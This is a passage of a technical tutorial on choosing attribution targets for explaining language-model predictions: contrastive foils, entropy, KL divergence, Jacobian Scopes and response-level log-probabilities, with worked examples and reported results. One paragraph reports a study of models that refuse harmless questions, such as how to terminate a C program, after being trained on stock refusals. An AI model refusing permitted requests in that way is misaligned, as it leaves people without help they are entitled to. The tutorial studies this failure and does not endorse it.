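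Their main measure is mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the deciding word always comes first in the attribution and 0.5 if it always comes second. These are the averages that Yin and Neubig report for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
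| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Contrast helps in every row, but only slightly. Random scores reach 0.58 and 0.59 because the sentences are short, so some of the plain methods do no better than chance.

The gains tend to be larger when the deciding word is further back. On GPT-2, the correlation across grammar patterns between this distance and the gain is 0.84 for gradient times input, 0.73 for the gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure. On GPT-Neo, the correlation is positive for the two gradient methods but −0.51 for erasure. The average distance ranges only from one token to about four, so the result provides little evidence about deciding words a page away.

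Contrastive explanations can do worse than plain ones when the deciding word comes right before the predicted word. In phrases like "this mouse", where "this" rules out "mice", plain gradient times input on GPT-2 scores a nearly perfect 0.98, while the contrastive version scores only about 0.5 to 0.6. But the plain method tends to favour the last token in any case, so its high score seems to come from the deciding word happening to be last. With an adjective in between, as in "those lucky guys", the plain method falls to about 0.35, below random, and the contrastive version scores between 0.45 and 0.48.

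Yin and Neubig also found that neither contrastive nor plain maps were consistently better when the model preferred the ungrammatical word. This result is hard to interpret because a model that chose wrongly may not have used the context word that determines the grammatical choice, and a faithful map would then rank that word low.

### The attribution method still matters

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) applies a different method, ALTI-Logit, to the same contrastive target. ALTI-Logit splits the difference between two logits among the input tokens by tracking what each token position adds to the difference at each layer. Each position holds a mixture of earlier tokens, so the method divides the position's contribution among those tokens in proportion to their shares of the mixture. If one position adds 10 to the difference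 and is half "upon", and another adds 4 and is one quarter "upon", then "upon" gets 5 + 1 = 6.

For the sentence "A report about the Impressionists has", with "have" as the foil, ALTI-Logit picks out "report", the singular noun that requires "has". Contrastive gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure all fail to pick out "report", and they disagree with one another.

The differences grow in longer sentences, where the subject is 8 to 16 tokens back on average and nouns of the opposite grammatical number come in between. On four sets of such sentences, with the smallest GPT-2, ALTI-Logit has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.57 to 0.64 and erasure has 0.37 to 0.45, while gradient times input is close to random at 0.22 to 0.36. In another task, the model has to end sentences like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" with the right name. ALTI-Logit scores a perfect 1.0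 there, and gradient times input scores 0.11, well below the random 0.25. Every method used the same contrast, so choosing a good target doesn't make up for a poor method. The comparison didn't include plain targets, so it doesn't show how much the contrast itself contributes.

Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of Yin and Neubig's grammar patterns because many of the sentences in them begin with words like "many" or "most". In "Many people have", the model could infer that the verb should be plural from "many" as easily as from "people", but the scoring rule counts only "people" as correct evidence. Any test of this kind assumes that the model uses the same evidence a grammarian would.

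### Whether the contrast helps people

Yin and Neubig also ran a user study to test whether contrastive maps help people predict a model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a sentence and two candidate words, such as "herself" and "himself", and guessed which one GPT-2 found more likely. They made 4,000 judgements, some with no explanation and the rest with one of four kinds of map. The model was right in exactly half of the examples, so always picking the correct word would do no better than chance.

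| Explanation | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.00% | 65.62% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 64.62% |

The gains from contrast are 1.62 and 1.50 percentage points, or 13 and 12 more correct answers out of the 800 judgements in each condition. The p-value for accuracy was 0.050, at the usual threshold, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and word pairs. Even with the best maps, people still answered incorrectly about a third of the time.

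Participants called 64.88% of the contrastive maps useful, compared with 46.50% of the plain erasure maps, but accuracy in predicting the model rose by only 1.5 points. A map's clarity is therefore not a reliable sign that it predicts the model well.

### Contrastive targets on newer models

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive targets to diagnose real mistakes by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They found the first token where an answer went wrong and took its logit minus the logit of a token that would have kept the answer correct. They attributed this difference using AttnLRP, which passes it backwards through the network and splits it among the inputs at each layer.

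One prompt was an instruction to write a Japanese travel plan in Shakespearean style, without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. With "and" as the foil, a negative score means that a token pushed the model away from the comma and toward "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a clearly negative score, and it did in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smallest one. The two models' scores can be compared because they are for the same pair of tokens.

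In most of the cases Tan and colleagues analysed from tests of instruction following, coding and software tool use, they could identify a likely cause from the input map alone. The likely cause was usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. These were human judgements, however, and two annotators initially agreed on what the maps showed in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the test. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88% of the coding cases.

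A test without human judgement gave stronger support. In all 60 failures tested, masking the highest-scoring tokens, 1.7 on average, made the model stop predicting the wrong token. A plain gradient method with the same target needed 3.7 tokens and failed in a few cases. Even when the model stops predicting the wrong token, it may not predict the right one. Tan and colleagues also compared methods here, not targets, so the benefit of a contrastive target over a plain log-probability remains unmeasured on these models.

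Mathematical errors were harder to explain. After writing that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4, the smallest model wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Both digits depend on the same numbers in the prompt. The mistake is in the calculation, which a list of influential prompt tokens can't show, whichever foil is used.

### Choosing a foil

The choice of foil should follow from the question, and the analyst should make it before looking at any map.

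If the question is what the model nearly wrote, the foil is the most probable token other than the one generated. That token may be a variant of the same word, so the analyst should check it. If the target is "black" and the foil is "Black", the contrast explains only why the model used a lowercase letter, and the analyst should move down the list of probable tokens to the first real alternative.

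For a mistake, the natural foil is the correct answer. Tan and colleagues search for it in steps:

1. Look at the model's ten most probable tokens at the point of failure and take the highest-ranked one that would lead to a more correct continuation.
2. If none would, look at the top ten of a larger model from the same family.
3. If that fails too, choose a suitable token by hand.

For their main results, they also required the model to recover the right answer after they substituted the foil. This strict requirement excluded about two thirds of the failures in the tests of instruction following and tool use, because no foil passed. The analyses therefore cover mistakes that changing one token can correct and leave out most of the others.

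When the model answers correctly, a contrastive explanation needs another token, the foil, to compare with the answer. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which studies models that route tokens among sub-networks, compares the reference answer with the highest-scoring other token. It fixes both tokens before changing anything inside the model. Choosing the foil again after each change would switch the target whenever the top two alternatives swapped places. Erasure and integrated gradients should likewise keep the runner-up at the real input as the foil throughout.

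When the question concerns one property of a word, the best foil forms a minimal pair with the target, differing from it only in that property, as "have" differs from "has". In an English-to-French example from Yin and Neubig, a model translated "your" as the formal *votre*. Without a foil, the attribution map highlighted only English words, which don't mark formality. With the informal *ton* as the foil, it highlighted the formal *Vous* and *pouvez* earlier in the French sentence. In another example, contrasting *il* with *elle* as translations of "it" highlighted the masculine phrase *nouveau vase*.

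Sometimes no single foil represents the alternative. Someone asking why a model wrote "he" and not a feminine word can contrast it with a group $F$ of tokens:

$$c_{t,F} = z_t - \log \sum_{v \in F} e^{z_v} = \log \frac{p_t}{\sum_{v \in F} p_v}.$$

The gradient of the contrast with a group of tokens $F$ is the average of the gradients of the contrasts with each member, weighted by that member's share of the group's probability. A group of one gives the ordinary contrast, and a group of all other tokens gives the log-odds from the previous section. As the group becomes more varied, the attribution map again mixes more of the reasons for the model's choice.

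To find coherent groups of foils, Yin and Neubig computed contrastive maps for frequent target words, using 10,000 foils over 500 sentences, and grouped the foils with similar maps. One group for "he" contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers", and one for "man" contained inanimate nouns such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". The tokens whose embeddings were closest to "she" were mostly pronouns of any gender, so similarity of meaning would have been a poorer guide to which foils share evidence.

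### Foils of several tokens

Many words take more than one token, and the interesting alternative may be a phrase. If the target and foil texts differ at one token and the rest doesn't matter, the analyst can contrast the two tokens where they part. Otherwise the foil needs forced scoring as a whole. For a target text $y$ and a foil text $y'$, the contrast is

$$\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_s \log p(y'_s \mid x, y'_{<s}).$$

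When we compare two texts, we score each token given the tokens before it in the same text, so the scores of the tokens they share before diverging cancel. After the texts diverge, the model computes their logits in separate contexts, and adding a constant to every logit in one context would change the comparison. We therefore need log-probabilities, which such a shift leaves unchanged.

Suppose the foil for *noir* is *blanc cassé*, "off-white", and the model gives *cassé* a probability of 0.5 after *blanc*. Contrasting only the first tokens gives a difference of 2 nats in favour of *noir*, and including *cassé* adds 0.69, for a total of 2.69. The attribution then also credits prompt tokens that make *cassé* unlikely. Each extra token can only lower a text's probability, so if the two texts have very different lengths, the attribution partly explains the difference in length.

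Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* pairs the two texts token by token. In its example, a model translating "I said hi to the manager" into Italian chose the masculine *il manager* over the feminine *la manager*, mainly because of the word "manager" itself. Pairing by position works here because the two sentences have the same length. With *blanc cassé*, it would mismatch every later token.

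The same example subtracts probabilities rather than logits, so the result also depends on tokens other than the two being compared. A prompt token that makes some third word more likely lowers both probabilities and usually narrows the gap between them, but it leaves the log-odds between the pair unchanged. The difference of logits or log-probabilities is better for a question only about two words.

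### Does the analyst's foil decide the answer?

One objection to contrastive targets is that analysts can get the answer they want by picking the alternative word. For example, they can choose "crying" to show that GPT-2 relied on "dog", or "walking" to show that it relied on "stop".

The plain log-probability also compares the target with foils, using all of them weighted by probability. These weights aren't chosen to suit the question being asked, and the resulting map doesn't show them. With a contrastive map, the reader knows which comparison was made. Jacovi and colleagues count this as an advantage because the reader can see which alternative a feature was useful against. "Dog" and "stop" can then both be correct explanations for "barking", each against a different alternative.

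An analyst can also measure how much the foil matters. With any method that allows subtraction, subtracting one contrastive map from another gives a map of one foil against the other. In the table above, switching from "crying" to "walking" lowers the score of "dog" by 2 and raises that of "stop" by 1.8, which are exactly the scores for "walking" against "crying" with their signs reversed. Two foils must therefore give similar maps if the model uses similar evidence to separate them from the chosen word. Tan and colleagues found such similarity in a small check on 12 failures. When they tried three other plausible foils for each failure, an average of 7.51 of the ten strongest supporting tokens stayed the same. Foils of different kinds could produce much less agreement.

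The objection does apply when an analyst tries many foils and reports only one. Choosing the foil in advance prevents this, and reporting its probability shows whether the model was close to writing it. If the model would never have written the foil, as with *parapluie* in place of *noir*, the attribution again includes the general evidence for an adjective, which the contrast was meant to remove. A very small difference between the two logits may also be unreliable, because rounding in low-precision hardware can shift it by about 0.5. Tan and colleagues therefore accept only pairs more than 1 logit apart. If a second reasonable foil changes which tokens rank highest, the analyst should report both maps, each with its foil.

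## Explaining the model's whole prediction or its uncertainty

A contrastive target needs two words to compare, but sometimes the analyst has no particular word in mind. The model may have sampled at random from several equally good phrasings, or the analyst may want to explain why the model's prediction was uncertain, regardless of what it then wrote. In these cases, the attribution target can be a property of the whole next-token distribution.

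### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

It is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. Entropy is a single number, so gradient times input, integrated gradients and erasure can all divide it, and Miglani and colleagues mention it as an alternative to a word's log-probability. Its gradient is

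$$\nabla H = \sum_v p_v \,(-\log p_v - H)\, \nabla z_v.$$

A prompt token therefore adds to the entropy $H$ when it raises the logits of improbable tokens, those with $-\log p_v$ above $H$, or lowers the logits of probable ones.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. If $p$ is the original prediction and $q$ is the prediction after some change to the prompt, it is

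$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

When the change erases a prompt token, each logarithm is that token's erasure score for the log-probability of $v$. The KL divergence is the average of these scores over the vocabulary, weighted by the original probabilities. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a model with a four-word vocabulary continues the prompt "The tired guest asked for a hot cup of". An analyst erases two of the prompt's words, one at a time. The probabilities in this example are invented.

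| Prompt | coffee | tea | water | juice | Entropy | KL from full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0 |
| "hot" erased | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| "tired" erased | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

Erasing "hot" changes the log-probability of "coffee" by 0.03 nats, so an attribution map for "coffee" would score "hot" near zero. But "hot" rules out the cold drinks, which lowers the entropy by 0.31 nats. Erasing "tired" changes the log-probability of "coffee" by 0.51 nats but leaves the entropy unchanged, because coffee and tea swap probabilities. The KL divergence reflects both effects and ranks "hot" first.

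The order of the two distributions matters because the first one sets the weights. $D(q \,\|\, p)$ for "hot" is 0.39, and it gives more weight to the words that become likely when "hot" is removed. Analysts usually put the original prediction first, which gives more weight to the words that were likely before the removal.

### Explaining why a model was unsure

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used entropy to study models that reject harmless questions such as "How do I terminate a C program?" They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same safety examples, except that the responses for one version opened with a stock refusal before giving a reason, while those for the other gave only the reason. They then removed single tokens from harmless prompts and measured how much the entropy of the first response token changed. No single word was an obvious target, since both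 refusals and answers can open in many ways.

For 79 prompts inspected by hand, the maps highlighted meaningful parts of the prompt in 78 cases for the model trained on reasons alone, but in only 7 for the model trained with stock refusals, where 48 maps highlighted words that merely sounded risky. The comparison is a little uneven, because first-token entropy may track refusal more closely in a model with one stock refusal. Such a model's first-token distribution is sharply peaked whenever it refuses, whereas a model without a stock refusal can refuse in many ways. The models' behaviour does fit the maps, however. On harmless prompts from the same collection, the model trained with stock refusals complied 39% of the time, and the model trained on reasons alone complied 71% of the time.

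High entropy can also come from wording. A model may give nearly all its probability to answers that state the same fact, but split it between "It" and "The" as the first word. Entropy over whole responses would be closer to what most people mean by uncertainty, but *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) explains that this requires considering every branch the model might have sampled. Even one token's entropy can be hard to obtain from a commercial service. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that some vendors reveal only the 20 most probable tokens. It groups the rest into a single "other" token, which probably underestimates the entropy slightly.

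### Why the gradient of KL divergence is zero

KL divergence from the original prediction has a peculiarity that rules out gradient times input. At the original prompt, $q$ equals $p$ and the divergence is 0. It can't go below 0, so this is its minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. The algebra agrees:

$$\nabla D = -\sum_v p_v \nabla \log q_v = -\sum_v \nabla q_v = 0,$$

where the second step uses $q = p$ and the last holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. Every prompt token would get a score of zero, however much the prediction depended on it.

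Erasure avoids the problem by making a large change. Integrated gradients also avoids it, because the gradient has to be zero only at the end of the path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) masks each token and uses the KL divergence as one part of the token's score. It adds this to a measure of how sharply the log-probability of the generated word curves as the token's embedding changes, then multiplies the sum by an estimate of how much information flows from the token to the prediction. Removing any of these parts lowered the method's test results. However, the combined score is hard to interpret because it adds a measure for the generated word to one for the whole distribution. HETA weights the two equally, so a high score could come from either.

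A third way is to look at the second-order term, which describes how the divergence curves upward from its minimum. If a small change in the prompt moves each logit by $\delta z_v$, then

$$D \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_v p_v \big(\delta z_v - \overline{\delta z}\big)^2, \qquad \overline{\delta z} = \sum_v p_v \, \delta z_v.$$

This is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. A change that raises all logits equally has zero variance, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the drinks example, raising the logit of "tea" by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.0012, and raising it by 0.2 gives about 0.0047, about four times as much. In matrix form, the variance is $\delta z^\top (\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\, \delta z$. The middle matrix is the Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of how quickly a distribution changes with its parameters.

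### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, build a fast attribution method on this matrix. It starts from the final hidden state $y$, the list of numbers from which the model computes the next token's logits. Each vocabulary token $v$ has its own vector $w_v$, and its logit is $w_v \cdot y$. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record $y$.
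2. Choose a direction $u$ in the space of hidden states and keep it constant.
3. Compute the single number $u \cdot y$ and run one backward pass, which gives its gradient at every token's embedding.
4. Take the length of each gradient as that token's score.

The score of token $i$ is $\lVert u^\top J_i \rVert$, where the Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding $x_i$. The score measures how far a small change in that embedding could move $y$ along $u$, relative to the size of the change. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, less than half as long as the forward pass.

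The choice of $u$ determines what the scores explain. Liu and colleagues propose three directions:

- Semantic Scope uses $w_t$, the vector of a chosen token. The number $u \cdot y$ is then the token's logit, and the scores are its plain gradient norms.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the distribution most, as measured by KL divergence.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, so the scores concern the length of $y$. Lengthening $y$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the model more confident. Multiplying the French logits of 3, 1 and 0 by 1.5, for example, raises *noir* from 0.84 to 0.94.

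To find the Fisher direction, Liu and colleagues express the Fisher matrix in terms of the hidden state,

$$F = W^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big) W,$$

where the rows of $W$ are the vectors $w_v$, and take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For changes to token $i$'s embedding, the second-order term of the KL divergence is then $\frac{1}{2}\delta x_i^\top J_i^\top F J_i \, \delta x_i$. A second derivative through a neural network normally includes the curvature of the network, which is expensive to compute. Here that part is multiplied by the first derivative of the divergence, which is zero, so the Jacobian alone gives the exact answer.

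Fisher Scope keeps only one direction of $F$, so it doesn't capture the whole distribution. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, that direction accounted for about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues on average, and the top ten directions for about 65%. When two tokens share all the probability, $F$ has a single direction, $w_1 - w_2$, and Fisher Scope is the gradient norm of the contrast between the two tokens. It picks the foil automatically, but because a norm has no sign, it doesn't show which of the two tokens the input favors.

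Temperature Scope can also miss part of a prompt token's effect on entropy, although Liu and colleagues present it as equivalent to explaining entropy. Lengthening $y$ lowers the entropy if its direction stays the same, but a token can also raise or lower the entropy by changing $y$'s direction without changing its length. An analyst interested in entropy can backpropagate from the entropy $H$ itself, which also takes one backward pass.

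### When the model picks one phrasing of many

Attributing a single token can be misleading in translation. The second line of Dante's *Inferno* places the narrator in *una selva oscura*, a dark forest. Suppose a model has written "I found myself in a" and gives "dark" and "forest" similar probabilities, since "a forest dark" is also possible in verse. A map for the chosen word's logit will probably highlight *oscura* if the model happens to write "dark" and *selva* if it happens to write "forest", so a random draw decides which map the analyst sees. Fisher Scope would give the same scores either way and should highlight both Italian words, because each shifts the balance between the two options.

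Liu and colleagues applied Fisher Scope to translations, including one of Dante, and found that whole phrases as well as single words influenced the model's predictions. In a simpler passage, each English word depended mainly on its direct counterpart in the source.

The problem is clearer with number sequences. A Llama model continued a series generated by a chaotic system, and its predicted probabilities formed a bell curve over about 20 number tokens. The true next value was 84. Semantic Scope for "84" highlighted only the inputs that raised that token's logit, although the neighbouring values were almost equally good predictions. Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches of the series that resembled the current one.

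Fisher Scope gave weak scores to the early numbers. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the method covers the entire vocabulary, including tokens that aren't numbers. I doubt this, because the Fisher matrix also weights tokens by probability, and the non-number tokens had very little probability. The main Fisher direction may instead have moved the bell curve along the number line, while Temperature Scope measured its width.

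### How the scopes performed

Liu and colleagues tested the scopes on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is hard to guess without the full context, and IWSLT2017 contains German talks with English translations. For each passage they ranked the input tokens, replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zeros, and averaged the resulting changes in the log-probability of the correct final word. A more negative average means the method was better at finding the tokens the prediction relied on.

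The table gives the best scope's score minus that of the better of two established methods, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input. A negative number means the scope did better.

| Model | LAMBADA | IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.036 | −0.049 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.055 | −0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.141 | −0.025 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.162 | −0.081 |
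| Gemma-3 1B | −0.109 | −0.037 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.110 | +0.145 |

The best scope was always Fisher or Temperature. Its advantage over the older method was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 settings, but modest, at roughly 3% to 12% of the older method's score. Liu and colleagues chose the best methods using the same passages they used to compare them, which makes the significance tests somewhat less reliable. The one clear loss depended on how they removed tokens. When they used padding tokens instead of zeros, a scope had the best or equal best average in all 12 settings.

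The scopes differ only in the direction $u$, so comparing them isolates the effect of the target. Fisher Scope had a better average than Semantic Scope in every setting, by 0.01 to 0.14, but Temperature Scope did worse than Semantic Scope in three settings.

These results are surprising at first because the test measures the log-probability of one word, so it should favour single-token targets, and neither Fisher nor Temperature Scope is given that word. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on most.

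Other differences between the methods could explain Fisher Scope's better result. The single-token methods attributed the correct word's logit, which doesn't account for rival words, but the test measured its log-probability, which does. They also used the lengths of vectors instead of signed scores, so they couldn't separate tokens that supported the correct word from tokens that opposed it. Being able to separate them is the main advantage of choosing a specific word to explain, and it would have helped in a test that gives higher scores for removing supporting tokens. A fairer comparison would include signed gradient times input on the log-probability, which Liu and colleagues did not test. And when a model is already confident of the correct word, almost any large change to its prediction takes probability away from that word, so explaining the whole prediction is nearly the same as explaining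 that word. The experiment therefore supports Fisher Scope over a raw logit, but doesn't show that it beats a log-probability or that it works better when several phrasings are equally good.

### Finding out which word an input favours

None of these targets shows which word a prompt token favours. If one token pushes the model from "tea" toward "coffee" and another pushes it equally strongly from "coffee" toward "tea", Fisher Scope gives them the same score. Entropy scores have a sign, but it only shows whether a token made the model more or less certain, not whether the answer it became more certain of is right.

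With erasure, the missing information is easy to recover because the KL divergence is a sum with one term per word. For "hot", the terms are 0.34 for tea, 0.02 for coffee and −0.04 each for water and juice, so "hot" mainly supports tea. With Fisher Scope, the analyst can compute $w_v \cdot u$ for the most probable tokens. Moving along $u$ raises the probability of tokens with high values relative to tokens with low values, and a contrastive target between a token from each group restores the sign.

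## Explaining a phrase or a whole response

Logits, contrasts and entropy each describe one position in a text. Someone who asks why a model gave a piece of advice or made a false claim usually wants an explanation of a run of tokens. The usual target for a run is its log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Choosing which tokens to include is harder than computing the sum, because a long response mixes facts with stock phrases and formatting, and each may depend on a different part of the prompt.

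### Adding up the steps

Take a fixed response $y$ and let $S$ be the positions of the explained span. Forced scoring gives a log-probability for every token, and the target is their sum over the span:

$$F_S(x) = \sum_{t \in S} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

When $S$ covers the whole response, $F_S$ is the response's log-probability. When $S$ starts partway through the response, the earlier words stay in the model's input, so $F_S$ measures how likely the span is given the prompt and those words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines the target for a selected statement this way.

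The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_{x_i} F_S = \sum_{t \in S} \nabla_{x_i} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A gradient-times-input map for a phrase is therefore the sum of the maps for its tokens. The same holds for erasure, and for integrated gradients if every step uses the same baseline and path. It also holds for Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs can be added to the baseline. Monteiro Paes and colleagues relied on this when they adapted a tool that explained only one output token at a time. They summed its scores over the output tokens to get an attribution for the summed log-probability.

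An analyst who stores a separate map for every response token can therefore explain any span later by adding the maps for its tokens. If the analyst needs only the total, one backward pass from $F_S$ is enough.

### Length and very small probabilities

Some tools divide the sum by the number of response tokens. Under forced scoring the response never changes, so this scales every prompt token's score equally and can't change their ranking.

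Dividing the summed score by the number of response tokens matters when comparing responses of different lengths. Suppose a prompt token adds 0.1 nats to the log-probability of every response token. Its summed score is 1 for a 10-token response and 20 for a 200-token response, while its average is 0.1 for both. If it instead adds 3 nats to a single token, the sum is 3 for both lengths, but the average falls from 0.3 to 0.015. The average suits influences that spread over a whole text, such as an instruction about tone, but it makes a decisive influence on one fact look trivial in a long answer.

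The probability of a whole response is a poor target because it shrinks so fast with length. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token response has a probability of about 0.01 and a 200-token response about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. At 500 tokens, the probability is below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so multiplying the token probabilities gives zero.

When the target is a probability, integrated gradients gives extra weight to gains late in the path from the baseline to the real prompt. This is already visible for a single word and becomes extreme for a whole response. Suppose the log-probability of a response rises steadily by 40 nats along the path. The last fortieth of the path then accounts for 63% of the gain in probability. A prompt token whose effect comes earlier gets almost no credit, and a 20-step approximation puts at most one point in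 that last fortieth.

### Two prompt tokens, three rankings

Even with log-probabilities, the ranking of prompt tokens depends on how the analyst combines the results from each generation step. Suppose a response has three tokens. Erasing prompt token A lowers the log-probability of the first by 3.0 nats and doesn't change the other two, while erasing prompt token B lowers all three by 0.8 nats each.

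| Erased | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum | Last two only | Each step scaled to 1, then summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.21 |

A has the highest total because it strongly affects one token. If the analyst explains only the last two tokens, A's total is zero and B's is the highest.

B also has the highest score in the last column, where the scores at each step are divided by their total before being summed. The effects on the first token total 3.8, so A gets 3.0/3.8, or 0.79, and B gets 0.21. B is the only influence on the other two tokens, so it gets 1 for each. This scaling gives every response token equal weight, however much the prompt affected it. It can help identify which prompt token influences the largest part of the text, but the scores no longer add up to a change in log-probability. It also magnifies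 noise. If the prompt effects at some step total only 0.01 nats, scaling multiplies them by 100, and a comma that the model would have written anyway counts as much as the answer. When some scores are negative, the total can be close to zero while the individual effects are large.

### Absolute values before or after summing

A prompt token can make one part of a response more likely and another part less likely. Miglani and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and the response "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." They report Shapley values for the three activities. The last three columns of the table below add up each row in different ways.

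| Prompt feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Signed sum | Absolute value after summing | Absolute values before summing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 2.23 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 0.11 | 1.32 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

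"Palm Coast" has the largest effect on both golfing and hiking, but the two effects nearly cancel when summed. Taking the absolute value after summing ranks "Palm Coast" last and "Lawyer" first, while taking it before summing ranks "Palm Coast" first and "Lawyer" fourth.

The signed sum shows whether a feature made this combination of activities more likely. The sum of absolute values shows how much the feature affected the individual activities, in either direction. A map of absolute values can't support a claim that Palm Coast "led to" the response, because Palm Coast made these three activities slightly less likely overall.

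Taking absolute values first also lets small errors build up. Suppose a prompt token has no real effect, but numerical error gives it a random score at each step, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. Over 200 response tokens, the errors mostly cancel in a signed sum, which is typically within about 0.7 nats of zero, but their absolute values add up to about 8 nats. Gradient norms behave similarly, because gradients from different steps can cancel in the norm of their sum but not in the sum of their norms. An analyst who reports a gradient norm for a phrase should say which of the two it is.

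### Four published targets

Published methods use different but closely related formulas for a whole response. Captum, the software library that Miglani and colleagues describe, sums the log-probabilities when the user supplies a response. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, averages them when it has access to the model's probabilities. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, multiplies the probabilities to get $P = p(y \mid x)$ and uses its log-odds, $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$.

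If the response in the three-token example has a log-probability of −0.6 nats with the full prompt, the scores for erasing A and B are:

| Target | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (Captum) | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Average (MExGen) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Log-odds of the response (ContextCite) | 3.77 | 3.14 |

All three targets rise and fall with $P$, so they rank single erasures in the same order. For long responses, the log-odds almost equal the summed log-probability because $1 - P$ is nearly 1. The two differ by only 0.01 when $P$ is 0.01. They differ much more for short, confident statements. A fall in $P$ from 0.999 to 0.99 changes the log-probability by 0.009 nats and the log-odds by 2.3, so the log-odds avoid the saturation that affects a confident single token. However, the log-odds of two sentences don't add up to the log-odds of the pair.

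ContextCite doesn't erase one thing at a time, however. It divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and then works in four steps:

1. Delete a random selection of sources, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
2. Force the original response and compute its log-odds.
3. Repeat this for a few dozen random selections.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present, using a form of regression (LASSO) that sets small weights to zero. The weights are the attribution scores.

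Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because a linear model can predict values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

Deleting many sources together also changes what a score means. If two sentences state the same fact, erasing only one may have no effect because the other remains. ContextCite deletes both in about a quarter of its runs, so it can give credit to each. On question answering and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat erasing one source at a time, attention weights, gradient norms and semantic similarity. This test compared whole methods, so it doesn't show how much the log-odds scale contributed.

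Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the log-probability of the response but change what it means to remove a token. They average over everything the model thinks could have stood in the token's place:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_v B(v)\, p(y \mid x_{i \to v})}.$$

Here $x_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$, and $B(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at that position given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so Shilpika and colleagues compute $B(v)$ with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of $v$ given the earlier prompt tokens by the probability of the later prompt tokens given $v$ and the earlier ones, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Doing this in full requires scoring the prompt and response once for every vocabulary token at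 every prompt position.

The score looks like erasure on the summed log-probability, but it behaves differently for predictable tokens. The average in the denominator includes the original token, so it is at least $B(x_i)\,p(y \mid x)$, and therefore

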